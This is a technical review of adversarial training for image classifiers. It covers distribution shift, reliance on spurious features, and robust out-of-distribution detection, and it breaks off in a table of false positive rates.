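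Pretraining doesn't correct for every shift, though. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on synthetic and real data. Pretraining and data augmentation often gave large gains over standard training, but the best method varied across datasets and kinds of shift. A hospital or a bird survey would therefore have to test methods on its own data, and it would usually do better to try a pretrained network before an adversarially trained one.

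## Reliance on spurious features

Experiments mostly contradict the hope that adversarial training makes networks rely less on spurious features. Networks trained against l_2 attacks usually rely more on image backgrounds than standard networks do, and l_∞ training gives mixed results. The hope is based on how attacks work. An attacker fools a network by altering details that people hardly notice, such as faint textures. Adversarial training discourages the network from using these details, so it has to use features that are harder to disturb, and those may also be the ones that still predict the label after the data change.

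### Brittle features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to features that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily change. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

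$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label under the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label until an attacker reverses the correlation. The average of the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model is one example. Standard training produces classifiers that rely on such features, and adversarial training penalises that reliance.

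To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained mostly robust features. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until it produced activations similar to the CIFAR-10 picture's in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Standard training on these new pictures gave a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they built the set with a standard network instead, the resulting network again had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

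Ilyas et al. (2019) built a training set that looks completely mislabelled to a person, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. They picked a new class for each picture, perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and used the new class as the label. A network trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary test pictures with the correct labels, so the perturbations must have contained features that predict the class in ordinary pictures.

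According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several sceptical research groups published responses in *Distill*, but they could not refute the experiments and instead largely replicated and extended them. However, non-robust features may not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit them.

Even if the account is right, it doesn't follow that adversarial training helps on shifted data. Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features work on new pictures from the same distribution. Whether a feature survives a shift is a separate question from whether it survives an attack, and all four combinations are possible:

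| | Still predicts the label after the shift | No longer predicts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to change with a small perturbation | A faint tissue texture that looks the same on every scanner | A faint pattern left by one make of camera |
| Hard to change with a small perturbation | The shape of a dog's muzzle | A tennis ball beside the dog |

Adversarial training favours features that small perturbations cannot easily change, while accuracy after a shift requires features that still predict the label. The argument that adversarial training reduces reliance on spurious features holds for the camera pattern. But if a network stops using the tissue texture and relies on the tennis ball instead, adversarial training has made it less accurate after a shift.

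### Two meanings of "spurious"

Researchers use "spurious" in two senses, which call for different tests. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) uses it for features, such as backgrounds, that predict the label throughout the training distribution but do not determine it. The tennis ball is spurious in this sense. Collecting ten times as many photographs from the same source would not remove the correlation, because the dogs in the new photographs would also have tennis balls.

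Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, use "spurious" for noise that is unrelated to the label but correlates with it by chance in a finite training sample. "Chance-correlated noise" is a clearer name. Among n training pictures, the correlation between the label and an unrelated feature is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 pictures and 0.004 for 50,000. More data therefore reduces the problem, but a network that combines thousands of noise features can still overfit to them.

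Noise that correlates with the labels only by chance in the training set doesn't help a network classify new pictures from the same source, so a network that ignores it does better on an ordinary test set. A spurious feature such as a tennis ball does help on that test set, so a network that ignores it may do slightly worse there and better after the distribution shift. Higher clean accuracy can therefore be evidence that a network has unlearned noise, but not that it has stopped using spurious features.

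Setlur and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues for the idea that adversarial perturbations consist of noise that correlates with the label by chance, but Ilyas and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite. They called non-robust features valuable and denied that they were artefacts of a finite sample, because features that matched the label only by chance would not have helped on new test images. An adversarial perturbation could contain both kinds of feature, but the experiments on mislabelled images provide evidence only for features that generalise.

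### A spurious feature that is harder to attack

A small example shows how adversarial training can make a classifier worse. Suppose each input has two features and a label of +1 or −1. The core feature is 0.3 times the label, so its sign always matches the label. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of training cases. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5, the l_∞ radius.

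| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, 90% agreement | Clean accuracy, 50% agreement | Clean accuracy, 10% agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of the core feature | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sign of the spurious feature | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The attacker can always reverse the core feature, because the perturbation radius of 0.5 is larger than the feature's magnitude of 0.3, but can never reverse the spurious one. No classifier has a robust accuracy above 90%, because inputs with the same spurious value but different labels are only 0.6 apart. Their balls of radius 0.5 overlap, so a classifier can be robustly right about only one of the two labels, at best the more common one.

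Every linear classifier that reaches 90% gets all the disagreeing cases wrong. To see why, give the core feature a positive weight a and the spurious feature a positive weight b. The attack lowers the score for the true class by 0.5(a + b), so the classifier is robustly right when the features agree only if

$$0.3a+b>0.5(a+b),\qquad\text{that is, if } a<2.5\,b.$$

To classify an unaltered input correctly when the core and spurious features disagree, the classifier needs 0.3a > b, or a > 3.33b. It can't satisfy both conditions, even with a constant added to the score or a negative weight. If the features agree only half the time after a shift, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the core feature alone would still give 100%.

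The outcome depends on the radius. Below 0.3, using the core feature alone gives perfect robust accuracy, so adversarial training gives no advantage to using the spurious one. At 0.4, a linear classifier that gives the core feature four times the weight of the spurious one still reaches the best possible robust accuracy of 90% and gets every unaltered input right. At 0.5, a classifier with a curved boundary could do the same, but at 0.6 no classifier could, because each rare input then lies inside the ball around a common input with the other label.

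The sizes of the features matter too. If the core feature had size 1 and the spurious one 0.3, an attacker with a radius of 0.5 could reverse only the spurious feature, and adversarial training would favour the core one. L_p training favours features that are hard to change within the l_p ball, whether or not they determine the label.

### The theorem for linear regression

Moayeri and colleagues study this effect in linear regression with Gaussian inputs X and outcome Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W, where W is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². The true weights θ* are nonzero only on the core features. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information about Y once the core ones are known.

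An l_p attacker with radius ε tries to increase the squared error of a model with weights θ. The best attack adds ε‖θ‖_q to the absolute error, where 1/p + 1/q = 1:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

Without an attack, the error is Gaussian with variance σ_θ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ_w², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its average absolute value is c₁σ_θ, where c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80. Expanding the square and averaging gives the theorem:

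$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=(1-c_1^2)\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

Adversarial training trades accuracy against the size of the weights, and the attacker's norm determines how to measure that size. If a spurious feature is an almost perfect copy of a core feature, a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each and make nearly the same predictions.

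| Attack | Size of the weights that training penalises | Weight 1 on the core feature | Weight 0.5 on each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l_1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| l_2 | Square root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| l_∞ | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Against l_1 and l_2 attacks, spreading the weight across the core and spurious features reduces the penalty, because the attacker has to divide a limited budget between them. An l_∞ attacker can change both features by the full amount, so spreading the weight doesn't reduce the penalty. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on the spurious feature gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature and reduces the l_∞ penalty to a third.

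The theorem gives only a formula for the loss, so Moayeri and colleagues minimised the loss numerically to see how much the best weights depend on the spurious features. Their model had two core and three spurious features, and they measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the sum of squared weights. With l_1 and l_2 attacks, this share rose with the attack radius. With l_∞ attacks, the model did not use the spurious features until they made those features larger, after which reliance rose with both feature size and the radius.

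They then broke the correlations by randomly changing how the spurious features depended on the other features. An adversarially trained model that could use all five features was consistently more sensitive to this shift than one restricted to the two core features. The restricted model sometimes had higher error before the shift, so using spurious features can reduce error when the correlations hold.

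Moayeri and colleagues point out that real spurious features are often mixed with core ones, as an object's colour is with its shape, and that the theorem concerns the loss over the whole distribution rather than a finite sample. The theorem therefore does not apply to noise that correlates with the label by chance. The penalty on large weights might even reduce reliance on such noise, since penalising weights is a standard way to reduce overfitting.

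### Tests on photographs

To test whether deep networks behave the same way, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard networks of the same architecture on five datasets. The adversarially trained networks, which another group had released, were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained at five l_2 radii from 0.25 to 5 and five l_∞ radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

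**ImageNet-9** groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other from a picture of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the versions shows how much a network depends on the background matching the object. This difference was larger than the standard network's for nine of the ten l_2 networks but only five of the ten l_∞ networks. Switching from same-class to random-class backgrounds reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with l_2 radius 5 by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

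**Waterbirds** contains cut-out birds on backgrounds of land or water. In 95% of the training pictures, land birds appear on land and water birds on water, but in the test set half the birds are on the wrong background. Accuracy on these birds dropped more for all ten l_2 networks and six of the ten l_∞ networks than for the standard network. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer for this task, to preserve the networks' robustness. The result therefore applies to a simple classifier that uses features from adversarial training on ImageNet. Adversarial training on the bird pictures themselves might have a different effect.

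The RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M datasets include maps of where the object or its core features are. Researchers add noise inside or outside the mapped area and compare how far accuracy falls, adjusting for the network's general tolerance of noise. A network that relies more on the object loses more accuracy when the noise covers the object instead of the background. In l_2-trained networks, relative sensitivity to the object fell on both datasets as the training radius grew. In l_∞-trained networks, it fell on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes.

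Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two datasets comes from the size of the spurious features. With ten very different classes, an attacker may have to change the background a lot before it indicates another class. With a thousand classes, a small change may be enough, so the background would have no advantage under an l_∞ attack. This explanation agrees with their theorem, but they did not measure the features' size.

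ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects, taken in people's homes with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet, and found that this ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks. The corresponding ratio for corrupted ImageNet images, which keep their backgrounds, stayed roughly constant. They conclude that adversarial training is harmful specifically when a distribution shift breaks spurious correlations.

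The ObjectNet result is weak evidence for this because the ratio doesn't fully adjust for clean accuracy. Even among standard networks, those with lower clean accuracy have lower ratios. On the made-up line in the previous section, the ratio drops from 80% to about 71% as clean accuracy goes from 75% to 60%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s had clean accuracies of 54.5% to 74.1%, compared with 75.8% for the standard one, so this difference should explain part of their lower ratio on ObjectNet. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, which have little to do with spurious backgrounds. The comparison with corrupted pictures covered only noise, blur and digital damage, so it left out fog, where adversarial training often does badly.

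Lower clean accuracy could also explain some of the larger gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, but probably not all of them. Each l_2 network in the collection has an l_∞ counterpart with similar clean accuracy. For example, the ResNet-50 with l_2 radius 3 has 62.8%, and the one with l_∞ radius 4/255 has 63.9%. Low accuracy alone should therefore have increased the gaps about equally often for both norms, but they grew in 19 of 20 comparisons for l_2 and 11 of 20 for l_∞. The theory predicts a difference in this direction.

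The l_2 results also hold for other architectures. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in five more pairs of networks, each with one standard network and one trained at l_2 radius 3. In a wider version of ResNet-50, l_2 training at radius 5 increased the ImageNet-9 gap by half. Some l_∞ versions of that network seemed to rely less on spurious features than the standard one, which the theory doesn't explain.

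### Spurious features can improve robustness

Moayeri and colleagues found a case where adding a spurious feature to the data made networks more robust to attack. The opposite would be expected if networks were vulnerable because they used spurious features. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures, making most pictures from five of the classes redder and most from the other five greener, and trained ResNet-18s on them in the standard way. They then attacked the networks on test pictures with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint matched the class more reliably, by up to four times as much as clean accuracy did.

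The tint raised every value in one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, so an attacker limited to the usual 8 steps could not remove it. Making the pictures lighter or darker instead gave the same result. The researchers also fine-tuned the ImageNet networks on pictures with matching or random backgrounds, and tested each network on the kind it had trained on. Matching backgrounds improved accuracy under attack more than clean accuracy in nearly all cases.

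Robust accuracy on data from the training source therefore doesn't reliably show whether a network uses the right features. Small perturbations can't erase the tint, so a network that relies on it can withstand them, but it will be wrong more often when the tints are swapped.

### When l_∞ training may help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions under which adversarial training reduces reliance on spurious features. Their data have a core and a spurious feature, both Gaussian. They describe how easily a classifier can separate the two values of a feature by

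$$m=\mu^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

where the feature's two clusters have means μ and −μ and covariance Σ. For a single feature with variance 1, m is the squared distance from zero to either mean. The spurious feature agrees with the label in a share ζ of the training data and in half the test data.

Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change as the classifier learns. Wang and colleagues use a two-stage procedure instead. They first fit a linear classifier to clean data and perturb every training point in the direction that most lowers the classifier's score for the true label. They then fit a second classifier to the perturbed points and compare the two classifiers on clean test data.

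When the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature and nearly always agreed with the label, training with either l_2 or l_∞ perturbations lowered accuracy on the test data. This matches the findings of Moayeri and colleagues. But training with l_∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the spurious correlation was only moderate, and this gain held for a wide range of separabilities. It could also raise accuracy when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. Training with l_2 perturbations gave no consistent gain.

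A simple explanation for the benefit when the core feature is easier to separate is that the perturbation weakens the spurious feature more. The calculations used an l_∞ radius of 0.01 and feature means from 0.5 to 3. Moving a feature by 0.01 towards the wrong class reduces its distance from zero by 2% if its mean is 0.5, but by only 0.3% if its mean is 3. This doesn't explain the gains with moderate correlation, which also occurred when the core feature was less separable.

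Wang and colleagues confirmed their calculations on two-dimensional synthetic data, and got similar results when they perturbed the data at every training step. They did not test real images, because the separability of image features is hard to measure or adjust. Their results might explain why some of Moayeri and colleagues' l_∞ networks relied less on backgrounds, but nobody can yet use them to predict whether l_∞ training will help on a given image dataset.

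### Reducing confidence instead of keeping the label

Setlur and colleagues use adversarial perturbations in a different way. Their method, called Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions (RCAD), moves each training picture a long way in the direction that raises the loss. It then trains the network to be unsure about the result. The objective is

$$\min_w\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p_w(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\,H_w\big(x-\alpha\nabla_x\log p_w(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

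Here p_w(y | x) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to label y for input x, and H_w is the entropy of its output, which is highest when all classes get the same probability. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original picture. The second term rewards uncertainty on the altered picture, and λ sets how much this term counts.

RCAD usually uses a step size α of 0.5, about ten times the 0.05 that Setlur and colleagues give as typical of adversarial training. This comparison is approximate because RCAD multiplies the gradient itself by α, while FGSM uses only its sign. Setlur and colleagues say the altered pictures no longer resemble the originals.

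More importantly, unlike adversarial training, RCAD rewards the network for becoming unsure further from the original picture and does not require it to keep the original label on altered pictures at any distance. A network could do well on the RCAD objective without being l_p-robust.

### Why a large step removes noise

Setlur and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear problem, RCAD removes a classifier's reliance on noise that correlates with the labels by chance. The problem has one true feature with mean βy, where y is the label, and d other features that are pure noise. The best classifier uses only the true feature, but standard training on a small sample also gives weight to noise features that happen to match the labels.

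RCAD starts from this standard solution. A step of size α moves the true feature from about βy to about (β − αw₁)y, where w₁ is the feature's weight. If α is large enough, the true feature is near zero for most altered points, and their scores come mostly from noise. The classifier is least certain when the score is zero, so increasing its uncertainty on these points mainly reduces the weights on the noise. After a small step, the true feature still dominates the score, so the same objective reduces the true feature's weight instead.

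The theorem shows that if the classes are far enough apart, the step size is in the right range and there are enough training examples, RCAD reduces the total weight on noise to any chosen level η in a number of steps that grows only as log(1/η). For convenience, the proof replaces the ordinary loss in the objective with a constraint and the entropy with a simpler function that behaves similarly. In a simulation with 20 training examples, accuracy stayed at or below 70% with standard training and reached 100% with RCAD at α = 0.7. With α = 0.01, RCAD relied on noise more than standard training did.

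This theorem doesn't carry over to adversarial training, which perturbs inputs in small steps and keeps their labels. It also doesn't cover spurious features such as tennis balls or backgrounds, because its setting includes no feature that predicts the label throughout the training distribution, and the test data come from that same distribution.

### RCAD and adversarial training compared

Setlur and colleagues also tested FGSM adversarial training and maximum-entropy adversarial data augmentation (ME-ADA), an earlier method by Zhao and colleagues. ME-ADA searches for altered pictures that raise both the loss and the network's uncertainty, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It adds these pictures to the clean training set with their original labels, so it is closer to adversarial training than RCAD is.

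The first three rows of the table come from an artificial problem in which two dimensions determine the class and all the others are noise. The other rows come from image datasets. All figures are accuracy on test data from the training distribution.

| Task | Standard | FGSM training | ME-ADA | RCAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 625 dimensions, noise 0.1 | 80.4% | 78.8% | 90.9% | 94.9% |
| 625 dimensions, noise 0.75 | 77.8% | 77.9% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
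| 1,000 dimensions, noise 0.1 | 74.3% | 72.0% | 83.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 73.2% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 training pictures | 28.5% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 500 training pictures | 11.9% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 14.8% |

The artificial problem is the most direct test of whether adversarial training stops a network from relying on noise that correlates with the labels by chance, and FGSM training did no better than standard training. In the first version of the problem, the standard network fitted its 20,000 training examples perfectly, so there was plenty of overfitting to remove. ME-ADA removed much of it while keeping the original labels, which suggests that RCAD's approach is not the only one that works. Setlur and colleagues did not report FGSM results for a range of radii on this problem, so a better-tuned version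 might have removed more.

FGSM training lowered clean accuracy on images except with 500 training images, where it raised it by 1.3 points. RCAD did better at every sample size. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when data are scarce, which is when chance correlations are strongest.

Another comparison supports the idea that RCAD's large steps matter. Setlur and colleagues trained a network on adversarial pictures with label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the original class to the others. With a step size of 0.02, this network did worse than RCAD. With 0.5, it did about as well, and slightly better on a few datasets. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from lowering confidence on heavily altered pictures, which differs from what l_p training does.

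### RCAD on corrupted and attacked pictures

In an appendix, Setlur and colleagues tested RCAD on shifted data from CIFAR-10-C. RCAD and ME-ADA both consistently beat standard training, by around 25 points on some corruptions, including Gaussian noise and glass blur. Neither was systematically better than the other.

These are large gains, but the comparison didn't include ordinary adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues' l_2 training at a small radius gained 36 points on Gaussian noise and 21 on glass blur, so RCAD may have no advantage over it. CIFAR-10-C also leaves the relation between objects and backgrounds intact, so a network could do well on it and still depend on spurious features in the training data.

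It is also unclear whether RCAD makes networks l_p-robust. Setlur and colleagues tested this with FGSM at a strength of 0.05. On CIFAR-100, the attack lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 74.5% for RCAD, from 73.2% to 73.1% for adversarial training and from 76.4% to 67.4% for standard training. The attack was very mild, since even the standard network kept 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Like any one-step attack, it may also have missed errors that PGD would find. Without results from a stronger attack, there is no reason to attribute RCAD's higher accuracy on clean or corrupted pictures to l_p robustness.

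## Detecting inputs that belong to no known class

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at detecting unaltered images that belong to none of its classes. It helps when an attacker alters such images to make the network accept them as members of a known class. Mangal and colleagues cite *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) to support their claim about out-of-distribution robustness, but that paper tested neither effect. It trained networks to have low confidence everywhere near unfamiliar images, but used standard training on familiar ones.

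### Confidence as a detector

A network with K classes computes a score f_k for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x)+\dots+\exp f_K(x)},\qquad \mathrm{Conf}(x)=\max_k\,p_k(x).$$

The network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and it can't be lower than 1/K. The simplest detector rejects every picture for which the confidence is below some threshold. A cat-and-dog classifier should ideally have a confidence of 50% on a horse.

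To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a random ordinary picture, from one of the known classes, gets a higher confidence than a random outlier, from none of them. If three ordinary pictures get 99%, 90% and 60%, and two outliers get 70% and 40%, the ordinary picture has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. When researchers need a threshold, they often choose the one at which the detector accepts 95% of ordinary pictures, and report the false positive rate, which is the share of outliers it accepts.

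Bitterwolf and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network detected CIFAR-100 outliers with an AUC of 84.3%. Standard training therefore gives a network some ability to detect outliers, even though the training data contains none.

### Raising confidence on an unfamiliar picture

An attacker who wants the network to accept an outlier x looks for the most confident prediction nearby:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{Conf}(x+\delta).$$

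PGD can search for this maximum. Because an outlier has no true label, the attack can raise the network's confidence in any class. With an l_∞ radius of 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps, this attack lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's AUC from 84.3% to 13.0%. The network was then more confident on most altered outliers than on most ordinary pictures.

Outlier Exposure is an older method that improves detection by training on outliers as well. It adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

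$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z_j)\Big].$$

The x_i are ordinary training pictures with labels y_i, and the z_j are outliers. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier, and κ sets the term's weight. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, as the outliers. Outlier Exposure raised the clean AUC on CIFAR-100 pictures to 92.4%, but the attack still lowered it to 11.0%. For example, the network had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee and high confidence on a nearly identical copy.

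Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET) applies adversarial training to outliers. It searches the ball around each outlier for the input on which the network is most confident and trains the network to be less confident there, whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps the original label. Like PGD training, ACET does not guarantee robustness.

### Bounding the confidence layer by layer

Bitterwolf and colleagues wanted to prove that no image in the ball gets high confidence. Their method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), uses interval bound propagation, which other researchers had developed for certifying classifiers. This technique replaces each number in the network's computation with an interval that must contain it.

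The first intervals run from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel value. Let W⁺ be a layer's weight matrix with the negative entries set to zero, W⁻ the same matrix with the positive entries set to zero, b the constants that the layer adds, and σ the activation function. If the previous layer's outputs lie between z̲ and z̄, this layer's outputs lie between

$$\sigma(W^{+}\underline z+W^{-}\overline z+b)\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma(W^{+}\overline z+W^{-}\underline z+b).$$

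A unit's output is largest when the inputs with positive weights are as large as possible and those with negative weights are as small as possible. Suppose a unit multiplies one input by 2 and subtracts another, the inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, and each can change by up to ε = 0.1. Its output can then range from 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0.

These bounds are always valid but can be loose. If the next layer subtracts one exact copy of this unit from another, the result is always 0, but the method gives an interval from −0.6 to 0.6 because it doesn't account for the copies always having the same value. The looseness tends to build up from layer to layer, which is one reason networks trained this way are usually shallow. Training on the bounds makes them much tighter because the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow.

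At the last layer, Bitterwolf and colleagues bound the difference between each pair of logits directly. They subtract the two classes' weights first, so anything that raises both logits equally cancels. Call the resulting upper bound on f_k − f_l within the ball U_kl, with U_kk = 0. Then every picture x′ in the ball satisfies

$$\mathrm{Conf}(x')\;\le\;\max_k\;\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-U_{kl}}}.$$

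With ten classes, and every difference between two classes bounded by 1, the confidence can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{1+9/e}\approx 23\%.$$

If the bounds are 5 instead, the limit is 94%, which is hardly useful as a guarantee. Bitterwolf and colleagues' network has a guaranteed limit of 22.7% for the chimpanzee photograph.

### Training on the bound

GOOD keeps the ordinary loss on the training pictures and adds a loss on the outliers that depends on the largest bound, U = max U_kl:

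$$\mathcal L_{\text{out}}(z;\epsilon)=\log\Big(1+\frac{U^2}{2}\Big).$$

The loss uses a logarithm because the bounds are very large at the start. If U is 1,000, the loss is only about 13, so it doesn't overwhelm the ordinary loss. When U is small, the loss is close to U²/2 and still pushes the logits together. Training was still unstable at first, and Bitterwolf and colleagues had to increase the radius and the weight of this loss gradually.

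A second difficulty was that some of the outliers belonged to CIFAR-10 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, but other pictures of those ten classes remained. If an "outlier" shows a dog, the network can guarantee low confidence on it only by also becoming less confident about dogs.

They therefore introduced a quantile version. It ranks the outliers in each batch by their worst-case loss and applies that loss only to those with the lowest values. The rest get the same loss with a radius of zero, which penalizes high confidence on the image itself but not on perturbed versions of it. With a quantile of 80% and 128 outliers in the batch, 102 get the worst-case loss and 26 get the zero-radius loss.

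### Results for house numbers and small photographs

Bitterwolf and colleagues report three kinds of AUC. The clean AUC uses the model's confidence on unaltered outliers. The adversarial AUC uses the highest confidence their attacks found for each outlier, and the guaranteed AUC uses a proven upper limit on how high that confidence could go. The true worst-case AUC lies between the last two. The ordinary pictures are unaltered in all three.

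The first half of the table covers networks trained on SVHN (photographed house numbers), with CIFAR-10 images as outliers and an l_∞ radius of 0.03. The second half covers networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers and a radius of 0.01.

| Training | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **SVHN** | | | | |
| Standard | 95.5% | 95.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
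| Outlier Exposure | 95.5% | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| ACET | 96.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 96.3% | 100.0% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| GOOD, all outliers | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Standard | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
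| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

On SVHN, GOOD gives an almost perfect guarantee without losing accuracy. House numbers look very different from CIFAR pictures, so the network can easily assign high confidence to one and low confidence to the other.

On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the 80% version's clean AUC is 6.8 points below Outlier Exposure's. Its guaranteed AUC is only 42.3%, so altered outliers could still usually get higher confidence than ordinary pictures. It is nevertheless provably better under attack than Outlier Exposure, whose AUC fell to 11.0% in an actual attack. Applying the worst-case loss to all outliers raises the guaranteed AUC to 54.2% but lowers the clean AUC to 70.0%, well below the standard network's.

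ACET's guaranteed AUC is zero because interval bounds give no useful guarantee for it. Its adversarial AUC of 74.5% may be too high, because networks trained to be flat around outliers often have a gradient of exactly zero there, which gives PGD no direction to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues used many restarts and also tried altered images that had fooled other networks, but they warn that they may still have overestimated the robustness of some methods.

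### Robust detection is a different goal from robust classification

GOOD trains the network to be uncertain within l_∞ balls around outliers. It leaves the training pictures of the known classes unperturbed, so it doesn't train the network to keep classifying a slightly perturbed dog as a dog. Setlur and colleagues' RCAD similarly uses perturbed pictures to teach uncertainty. Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't compare GOOD with networks trained for l_p robustness on the known classes, so their experiments don't show whether such training affects how well a network detects unknown classes.

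Bitterwolf and colleagues compare GOOD with an earlier classifier that used interval bounds to certify its answers on the known classes. The earlier classifier's accuracy was 85.2% on SVHN at a radius of 0.01 and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while GOOD's was 96.3% and 90.1%. They present this as evidence that some worst-case properties other than adversarial robustness can be certified with little loss of accuracy.

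If "none of these" is treated as an extra class, GOOD certifies a kind of l_∞ robustness at the outliers, which is one possible defense of Mangal and colleagues' citation. But GOOD trains for this property, so it isn't a further benefit of l_p robustness, as better detection of unaltered outliers would be. On CIFAR-10, the clean AUC, which measures that detection, fell as the worst-case loss covered more of the outliers.

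One result does show such a benefit. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on handwritten letters, which the networks had never seen. The clean AUC was 92.7% with Outlier Exposure and 99.0% with GOOD applied to all outliers at a radius of 0.3. GOOD's average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, where Outlier Exposure's was 87.9%. Robustness around outliers can therefore improve ordinary detection when the known classes are simple and the training outliers don't contain them. The guarantee did not carry over to letters, where the guaranteed AUC was only 3.3%.

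### Does ordinary adversarial training help?

The more direct test measures how well networks with l_p adversarial training on the known classes detect outliers. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) did this for CIFAR-10 networks, with PGD training at an l_∞ radius of 8 brightness steps. It tested several detectors that depend on the classifier. ODIN rescales the logits, slightly perturbs the picture to raise the classifier's confidence, and then thresholds that confidence. Network Agnostophobia, like Outlier Exposure, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on outliers. The Mahalanobis detector uses the distance from a picture's internal features to those of the nearest class instead of confidence.

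The table gives their false positive rates for ImageNet pictures from classes that CIFAR-10 lacks, so lower is better.

| Detector | Unaltered, standard network | Unaltered, adversarially trained | Attacked, standard network | Attacked, adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODIN | 24.7% | 72.8% | 100.0% | 49.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | 31.1% | 68.6% | 100.0% | 65.6% |
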